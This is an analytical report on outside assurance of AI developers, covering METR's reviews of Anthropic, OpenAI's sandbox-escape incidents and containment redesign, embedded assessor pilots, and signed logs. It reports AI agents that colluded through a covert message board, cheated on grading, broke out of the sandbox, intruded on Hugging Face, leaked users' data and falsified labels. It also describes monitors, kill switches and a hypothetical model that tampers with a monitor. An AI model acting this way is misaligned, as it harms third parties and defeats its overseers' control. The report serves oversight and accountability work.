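Anthropic's ratings became more cautious while METR was reviewing them, and the company revised at least one report partway through a review. METR's criticism may have contributed, but the models were also becoming more capable, which would have justified higher ratings anyway.

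### Redactions and the right to veto

The November review was part of a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on it for eleven weeks. METR interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

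METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and said that 1.3 or 3 times that rate would not be surprising. Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

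This reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research would help competitors do the same. But the same information could also show that a risk was greater than the company had said, and readers can't tell which redacted passages would show this. METR's terms reduced this problem by letting METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

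METR had access to both versions of Anthropic's August report and saw a difference that public readers would have missed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but omitted how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was about it.

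The terms for the October review of the misalignment section were weaker. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither. The reviewers made small changes in response to its comments but kept all their conclusions. The veto could still have influenced what they chose to write, and if Anthropic had used it, the public might never have learned that the review existed. METR expects different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced a new policy on independent evaluators.

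The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from Anthropic's management and can appoint members of its board, can also request an outside review of the risk reports. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so for the August report.

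## OpenAI's containment of models in training after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their skill at cyberattacks escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has since rebuilt the environments where it trains and tests its most advanced models, and has published a good deal about the new design. Its staff can test the design by trying to break it, but most outsiders have to rely on what has been published.

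### The July intrusion

OpenAI runs these tests in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that limit what a model can run and reach. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' full ability, so it left off the safeguards it applies to the models customers use.

The exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, but the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI meant them to work separately, yet they found a way to leave each other messages, and 93% of the exercises they discussed were among those 198. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents then looked for solutions on other companies' systems. Most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they had read how the public version of ExploitGym was graded and wrongly believed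 that OpenAI's version was equally strict. The break-in therefore did not raise their scores.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. An unreleased research model did most of this. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but the others continued.

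### The assumption that failed

OpenAI had relied on a tested sandbox to contain any model it put inside. It was already monitoring many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these evaluations, which it considered less risky. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

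The sandbox had one deliberate opening, a shared service that let agents install software, and that service had flaws nobody knew about. The coding agent's passwords could leak through the same kind of opening.

A sandbox's record of containing older models is also weak evidence that it will contain a new one. OpenAI has described an earlier case in which a model worked for an hour until it got past restrictions on outside access. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. A long period without escapes may therefore mean only that the models had never tried very hard.

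### Who noticed, and when

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. | The significance of this did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage. |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation. | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. |
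| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken control of the software service. | OpenAI made repairs, told the software's maker on 6 July and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face had found an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent. | It told the public. |
| 19–20 July | Another security alert led OpenAI's investigators to the agents. | OpenAI informed Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. |

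OpenAI had three chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face, so a lack of alarms was only part of the problem. Staff who had seen the message board in May could have told the July responders what they were dealing with. Hugging Face also disclosed the incident publicly three days before the alert that led OpenAI to find the cause.

Outsiders learned the rest slowly. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details and that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the exact date of the attack. Hugging Face then published its own report, which Fortune (2026) covered on 29 July. On 31 July, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) noted that OpenAI had found more affected organisations than it first reported. OpenAI published its full account on 26 August, three months after agents first reached the internet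 through the software service. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour the same day.

On 16 September, OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing an internal process for raising such problems. By late September, OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of other cases in which agents under test took unauthorised actions online, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). Some of these cases affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in some the agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

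### Isolation and monitoring

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes different protections for research, use by staff and public release. During research, a model has not finished its safety training, so OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once staff start using the model for real work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, so isolation offers much less protection and OpenAI depends more on the model's good behaviour, filters and monitoring.

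OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists three layers of containment around each training job. A sandbox limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates the job from the computer it runs on, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

Like Anthropic's four lines of evidence, the layers add much protection only if they fail for different reasons. In July the agents repeatedly exploited one shared service. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had removed potentially vulnerable shared services and designed the new network controls so that breaking one component would not by itself give a model internet access.

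OpenAI also has groups of its strongest models try to break out of containment, as described in its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Human attackers probably couldn't test containment as well at that scale, but a model that would try to escape later might not report every weakness it found.

Monitoring is OpenAI's main way of detecting suspicious activity. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity for every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring required computing power equal to roughly 20% of that being monitored. It aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most severe alerts, staff were expected to pause the job unless they could show within another 30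 minutes that the alarm was false. On 27 June, by contrast, the evaluation had kept running because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. By November OpenAI had also made jobs stop automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the July agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour, and they may not do as well if the next escape looks different.

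### The 35-second stop

On 9 November OpenAI announced a central system for tracking and halting research jobs, which it describes in *Control Room*. The system works at a mediation point, a place through which every action of a given kind must pass. OpenAI put the control where jobs request model output, because an agent can't take another step without more of it.

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitor sends Control Room the ID of the job that should stop. When the job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software stores recent permissions for a short time instead of checking on every request. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

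Researchers don't have to build a stop function into their own programs, so a badly written experiment should stop as easily as a well-written one. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, frontier research jobs get no output until it works again. Every fault in Control Room therefore delays OpenAI's research, but a model would gain nothing by disabling it.

The same design could help an assessor, who needs a complete list of the research jobs that use a model before she can sample from it. Control Room already keeps track of every such job. If the software also withholds output from jobs missing from the list, leaving a job off would be difficult.

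The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor orders the stop. On 20 September, before OpenAI announced Control Room, an agent on a search task got limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed. Control Room should fix that failure, and automatic stops should remove the wait for a human decision, but neither would recover data that an agent had sent out in the first 15 minutes.

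Isolation failed in both July and September, but the September failure was detected much faster. In July, the agents had regained internet access eleven days before an alert exposed them.

### The two pauses

The first pause began in late July and lasted two weeks. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from scores, on its newest models intended for release. It announced the pause on 18 August, when its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI said it had slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of the company's safety framework. With the right tools, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person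 guiding each step.

OpenAI's other work continued. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that after OpenAI moved Astra into stricter environments on 7 August, the computing power allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. A rise in other models' share offset about 85% of that drop. This is consistent with OpenAI's statements, since it never promised to use less computing power overall. But when a company says it has "paused", outsiders need to ask which models and which kinds of work it means.

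OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models a second time, from 20 September to 1 October, because an agent had reached the chatbot. It disclosed the incident on 25 September and added blocks in two independent layers before restarting. Kahn's conclusion that the August improvements had been insufficient is hard to dispute.

### Safety cases for continuing a run

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the second pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI is still working on a framework to turn the guidelines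 into fixed practice.

The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents. Judging by OpenAI's other rules from the same months, the technical part of a case would need evidence that the model has no route to the internet, that a single failure would not open one, and that monitoring covers the whole run. The operational part would establish who receives alerts, how quickly they must act, who can stop the run and who must approve a restart.

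For past incidents, the case would have to explain what went wrong and show that the fix works. OpenAI set a similar condition for itself in September, when it said it would keep training paused until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked the system again.

Such a requirement might have changed OpenAI's decision on 7 July to restart the evaluations after repairing the software service. The people in charge did not yet understand the message board or what the internet access meant for containment. Anyone writing a case for the restart would have had to explain how the agents got so far, and might then have found the team that saw the first signs in May. Writing a case does not ensure this, however. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case had years to consult those who knew about the leaks and never did.

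Training poses a difficulty that aircraft don't, because the model changes during the run. OpenAI found that rates of complex cheating and unauthorised communication rose during a training run that contributed to the model behind the July intrusion. Test results from the first week could therefore be out of date by the sixth, and a case for continuing the run would need fresh evidence at intervals. Writing cases during training partly addresses the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI developers start with a finished model.

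According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can review the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Neither body is independent of OpenAI, so their approval gives outsiders no third-party assurance.

### What outsiders can check

| Who can check it | OpenAI's statement | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any outsider | Agents broke into Hugging Face in July. | Read Hugging Face's own report. |
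| An outsider with the right records | OpenAI told the software's maker about a flaw on 6 July. | Ask the maker. |
| An assessor with access | Frontier training has no live internet access. | Try to get out from inside, on jobs the assessor picks. |
| An assessor with access | Control Room halts output within 35 seconds, and also if it fails. | Order a stop without warning and time it, then switch Control Room off. |
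| An assessor with access | Monitoring covers all frontier research jobs. | Compare the monitors' records with records of computing use. |
| An assessor with access | Monitors noticed the September escape within 15 minutes. | Read the original alerts and network logs. |
| Nobody, fully | OpenAI looks for incidents and discloses them where possible and appropriate. | Outsiders can find a missing incident but cannot show that none is missing. |
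| Nobody yet | OpenAI will stop a run if the evidence falls short. | Wait for a case in which stopping is costly. |

Most of what OpenAI has published about its new design falls in the middle of the table, and for now readers have only OpenAI's word for it. Its account of what happened in July is better supported, because OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings, and METR and Redwood Research examined the models' behaviour. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November, in which four outside groups assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

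Outsiders can sometimes test whether OpenAI's list of incidents is complete, because an agent that reaches someone else's system may leave traces there. In September Transluce, an independent research organisation, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on the 19th and 20th. Kahn reported that OpenAI had not answered his questions about this. Transluce's evidence is valuable because it came from outside OpenAI's control, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI missed or withheld anything. Transluce would have no such evidence of an escape that reached only OpenAI's own computers.

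Readers also need to notice how much a statement covers. OpenAI said that the July intrusion did not affect its customers' data. That can be true even though agents leaked ChatGPT users' images in other incidents, but someone who read only the July report could easily have been too reassured.

### The case for secrecy

OpenAI has good reasons to keep some containment details secret. Describing an unrepaired flaw helps anyone who wants to exploit the flaw, including against other companies that run the same software. Models may also read what their developers publish. The July agents studied ExploitGym's paper and code and used what they found to plan their actions. A future model could do the same with a detailed description of its sandbox.

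But secrecy also protects a company from embarrassment. An attacker would have gained little from knowing that staff had seen warning signs in May, or that someone had decided on 27 June to let the evaluation run. Those facts are strong evidence of how well OpenAI was supervising its models, and the public learned them only in August.

OpenAI's conduct suggests that much of the secrecy can be temporary. It told the software's maker about the first flaw within days, and in August it published a long technical account of the July escape that other developers can use to examine their own systems. It could keep the current design's layout and any open flaws confidential while publishing results, such as how often its strongest models got out during testing, how long the monitors took to notice and how many jobs ran without monitoring. An assessor could then confirm the figures and say whether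 the confidential material would change readers' conclusions, as METR did with Anthropic's redactions. Publishing even those figures carries some risk, since a high escape rate could encourage attackers to try, so OpenAI might reasonably withhold them until it has made repairs.

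## Outside assessors working inside AI companies

Outsiders would need access to OpenAI's systems to check most of the company's statements about its new containment. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outsiders that kind of access by letting them work inside the company much as employees do. An assessor who works this way is an embedded assessor, though the companies often say "evaluator".

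### The September pledges

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. As a first step, he proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the company's finished models and how it trains them. Amodei considered this access the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

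Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access without waiting for its competitors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without its editorial control. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), relaying a CNBC report, added that Anthropic could still make limited redactions.

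Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge the same day. He promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, gave a technical reason for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, which arose much earlier in development. Some severe risks also appear while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on how well the company monitors its models and responds to alerts. Someone who tests only the finished model would not learn that staff had seen warning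 signs in May.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

| Assessor | What it assesses | What it can examine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | At first, selected models and checkpoints (versions saved during training), training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
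| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | Samples of the run's checkpoints, of its training and test records, and of its monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a good score | A handful of models with their raw written reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
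| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, and how to find and fix problems there | The models' internal activity, using Goodfire's own software |

Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce's six-week pilot starts in early December, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027. METR can set its own priorities and change its methods as it learns more, but only within one agreed training run. Outsiders can also test a company's monitoring systems by trying to get harmful behaviour past them.

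The pilots also differ in whom they mainly serve. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make models safer. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Goodfire's pilot may do more to prevent harm than any of the others, but it is a weak form of third-party assurance, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. By contrast, Apollo plans two public reports, and Transluce is writing for both the company and the public.

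OpenAI provides Transluce with computing power, devices and a workspace, but does not pay Transluce or its staff. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said that it offered to pay all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results. Under these terms, assessors don't need to report favourable results to be paid, but they may still hope to be hired again, which probably influenced Gujarat's auditors.

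### Four claims for Apollo to test

Apollo's assessment is organised around claims about safety, which it tries to verify or refute. OpenAI lists four:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and simulated attacks do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines subversion as a model's attempt to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors.

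Starting from explicit claims avoids the vagueness that Barrett and colleagues found in Google DeepMind's main claim. The third claim is clear enough that a single well-documented attempt would refute it.

Verifying it is much harder. Suppose OpenAI's staff start a million sessions with a model in a month, and Apollo reads 3,000 of them at random and finds no attempt at subversion. By the same arithmetic as for the SOC 2 auditor's clean sample, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or 1,000 attempts a month. Apollo could use its time better by starting with the sessions that OpenAI's monitors flagged, but then it would probably miss whatever the monitors missed.

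The fourth claim is therefore the most important. If a model could plan subversion without leaving readable signs, clean test results would be weak evidence for the second claim, and clean records of internal use would be weak evidence for the third. Apollo could undermine much of OpenAI's argument by refuting the fourth claim, even without finding an actual attempt at subversion.

Earlier joint work by Apollo and OpenAI gives some reason to look closely at the first claim. They found that during reinforcement learning, models can increasingly favour what they think a grader wants over what users ask for. This shows that training can teach models unintended goals, though the behaviour isn't subversion.

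The main weakness of this design is that the assessor may examine only what is on the list. None of the four claims covers how staff respond to alerts, although that was a large part of what went wrong in June and July. METR's freedom to choose its own questions makes its pilot a useful complement to Apollo's.

### What the assessors may publish

OpenAI's earlier terms gave assessors much less freedom. In 2025, OpenAI reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contract excerpts it released defined confidential information to include the assessor's own work product and the terms of the contract, so an assessor needed permission to tell readers what the contract stopped her from saying. As recently as June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

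Apollo's new terms have four main parts:

- **Redaction.** OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
- **Attestation.** Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
- **Refusals.** If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.
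- **Limits.** Apollo can describe the conditions it worked under, the questions it could not assess, and the effect of any redactions.

The rule about unfavourable findings is hard to enforce because nearly any serious finding about an unreleased model involves something confidential. OpenAI could often give a legitimate reason for a redaction that also happened to spare it embarrassment. The right to describe limits probably protects readers more. If OpenAI removes the main evidence for Apollo's most serious conclusion and Apollo says so, readers at least know to ask about it.

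The attestation rule reasonably protects a company from having employees' mistaken or casual remarks published as if they were official statements. But employees are also the best source for some of the most embarrassing facts, such as who knew about a problem and decided to do nothing. The rule gives OpenAI considerable control over whether those facts are published.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similar redaction terms for Transluce but adds a major restriction. Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it cannot publish results about such models. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee can also hear disputes about access and redactions. Transluce will tell the public what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals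 affected its conclusions.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists this among the principles the company announced in September. As with OpenAI's own disclosures, a delay makes more sense for an unfixed flaw than for a finding about how staff behaved.

### A finding on its way to the public

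To see how these rules work together, suppose Apollo reads records of internal use and discovers that an unreleased model edited a monitoring program so it would skip certain files. In an approved interview, an engineer then tells Apollo that her team noticed the edit weeks earlier and did not report it.

Apollo found the edit in the records, so it can write about it without OpenAI's confirmation. The finding refutes the third claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove it just because it looks bad. OpenAI could ask Apollo to delay publication while it repairs the program, and to redact the program's name and the way the model got around it, which another model might imitate. Apollo might then say in the published report that a model weakened a monitor, that OpenAI withheld the technical details, and that Apollo saw those details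 and they support the conclusion.

Apollo handles the engineer's statement differently, by asking OpenAI to confirm that the team knew. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can look for independent proof, such as a dated entry in the team's records, and publish what that proves. If no such entry exists, or Apollo can't access it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm information relevant to how staff responded. Even this sentence might expose the engineer if only a few people on the team had spoken to Apollo.

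A bank deciding whether to use OpenAI's agents would learn from the report that a model had tampered with a monitor, but might not learn that staff had known and kept quiet. That silence could easily matter more to the bank, because a company can fix a program faster than it can change how its staff handle bad news.

If Transluce had found that a model available only to OpenAI's staff made the same edit, Transluce could not have published even the first part. The board committee would have received the finding, and the bank would have learned of it only if OpenAI chose to disclose it.

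### Access short of an employee's

Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots and called the four assessors good choices, but concluded that the pilots do not meet Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees about its own pilot, writing that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House's September accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible.

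Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

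OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

The access an assessor needs depends on the question, so both sides have a point. Transluce doesn't need to read employees' messages to judge whether a test captures deception. But an assessor checking whether the company handles warnings properly needs to see what employees said to each other when one came in. In the July incident, model records would have shown the agents' message board, but not why the team that saw it in May failed to alert the right people. Von Arx also pointed out that employees help assessors find their blind spots, which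 is difficult if the company has to approve each employee first.

Another drawback of the rule about unapproved employees is that if an employee wants to tell an assessor about a problem, OpenAI will find out that she has approached the assessor before she can explain it. OpenAI needs some control over who discusses its secrets, but it could instead let employees contact assessors confidentially and restrict what the assessors may publish.

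### Three dismissals

Employees had reason to consider this risk before the pilots began. OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press covered the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

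The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have sensible rules about how to send confidential material to an evaluator, and someone whose job is to work with evaluators can break them. Outsiders would need to see the rules, the messages and records of how OpenAI treated similar cases to judge whether the dismissal was fair, and the company controls all of these.

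*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argued that the dismissals expose the dangers of self-policing. Koch helps whistleblowers at AI companies, so he usually sees such disputes from the employee's side. But even if OpenAI was right about the three researchers, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell METR or Apollo. Assessors can't easily measure this, because they don't know what employees would otherwise have told them. Clear written rules about what employees may share with assessors, and a promise not to punish anyone who follows them, would help.

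### Closeness and power

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the bank supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Julie Andersen Hill, an expert on bank regulation and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, objected that the two have very different powers. Supervisors at a large bank can order it to stop a line of business, limit its growth or replace its managers, and in extreme cases they can close it. The evaluators Amodei proposed can only investigate and report.

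Hill also acknowledged that bank supervision has a poor record in some respects. Supervisors have failed to prevent major bank collapses, and after a crisis critics often accuse them of having been too close to the banks. Embedded assessors could also become too close to the company, because they share an office with the people whose work they judge, depend on them for explanations, and may come to like them. QinetiQ's uncritical approval of the Nimrod safety case shows that an adviser can be too accommodating even without being embedded.

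Assessors also have practical reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI. The company chose all four of them, can reject individual Transluce staff over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest, and decides whether to grant more access. Transluce hopes to do a larger assessment next year. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is evidence of Goodfire's independence, but an assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has an unusual conflict of interest.

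OpenAI's rules for the pilots include disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Using four organisations also helps, since one lenient assessor would stand out if the others found serious problems. The comparison would work better if their questions overlapped more. Nobody currently repeats a sample of another assessor's work, as the backcheckers did in Gujarat.

Hill thinks that if an AI company picks its evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions, the arrangement is much like an internal compliance department. The comparison is too harsh on assessors who can publish, because a compliance department can't tell the public that management withheld evidence. NPR reports that METR's November findings on the pace of Anthropic's research prompted calls for new regulation, although METR had no power over Anthropic. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the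 security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models for several developers, said evaluators have no veto but can force the company to make an informed decision before a release.

Amodei has since proposed adding some of the missing power. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reports that he also wants the government to block new models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. The evaluators would then resemble nuclear inspectors, because a government could act on their reports. Until such a law exists, an embedded assessor is at most a detective control on the company, and the company decides what to do about anything she finds.

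### Models that recognise a test

Even a fully independent assessor may get a misleading picture if models behave differently when their input looks like a test. Apollo's *Scheming research* page describes several recent cases.

In September, Apollo tested a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for three days and could see the model's written reasoning on two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, 41% to 51% of Astra's samples contained a remark that it might be in a test. Because of these remarks and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

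Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon also misbehaved much less than earlier models and mentioned much more often that it might be in a test. When Apollo asked the model whether it was being evaluated, it wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought" and then reasoned about being honest in both its reasoning and its answer. Assessors read a model's reasoning hoping to see something it did not write for them, but this reasoning addressed them directly, even if it was entirely sincere.

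Embedded assessors can partly remedy this by studying records of ordinary work. A model has less reason to suspect a test when an OpenAI engineer asks it to fix some code than when it is in one of Apollo's artificial scenarios. An assessor could compare how often the model falsifies data in tests and in real use. If it does so much more often in real use, the tests are misleading, which an outsider who sees only the tests could not discover.

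Training records are less helpful here, because a model in training is nearly always working for a score. Records of internal use could also become less informative if models learn that assessors read them. Apollo's fourth claim, that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, may become harder to support for the same reason.

### What Anthropic has in place

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting company Accenture, six days after Amodei's essay. According to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead work that includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or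 how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

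Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer than OpenAI's pilots to what both chief executives promised. But METR's wide access does not mean the public sees much more, as Anthropic's redactions to the November study showed.

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's position is more complicated than METR's because Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI and plans to invest alongside Anthropic. A finding that Anthropic's models were unsafe for business use could hurt Accenture's other work. Accenture's knowledge of how companies use AI is valuable for finding faults, but someone relying on the assessment might give more weight to a favourable report from METR.

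Anthropic has made a promise that METR could help verify. Amodei wrote in his November essay that the company would delay the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to give engineers time to build better safeguards. Outsiders can't see whether that training has started, but an evaluator with access to Anthropic's computing records could check. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said OpenAI had taken a similar step, but none of the four pilots at OpenAI was designed to examine it.

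## Signed logs and hardware attestation of agent actions

Embedded assessors see only what the company lets them see. Cryptography lets outsiders check a few narrower facts without relying on anyone's goodwill. A signed log can show that nobody has altered the record of an agent's actions since the operator wrote it, and hardware attestation can show which program was running when the agent acted.

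### Hash chains

Both techniques use hashes. A hash is a short value that a standard formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a common formula, produces 32 bytes however long the file is. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.

Suppose the software firm's gateway keeps a log of every connection it allows or refuses. Each entry after the first includes the hash of the entry before it. If an engineer later edits entry 500, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 501. She can correct that copy, but that changes the hash of entry 501, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 502.

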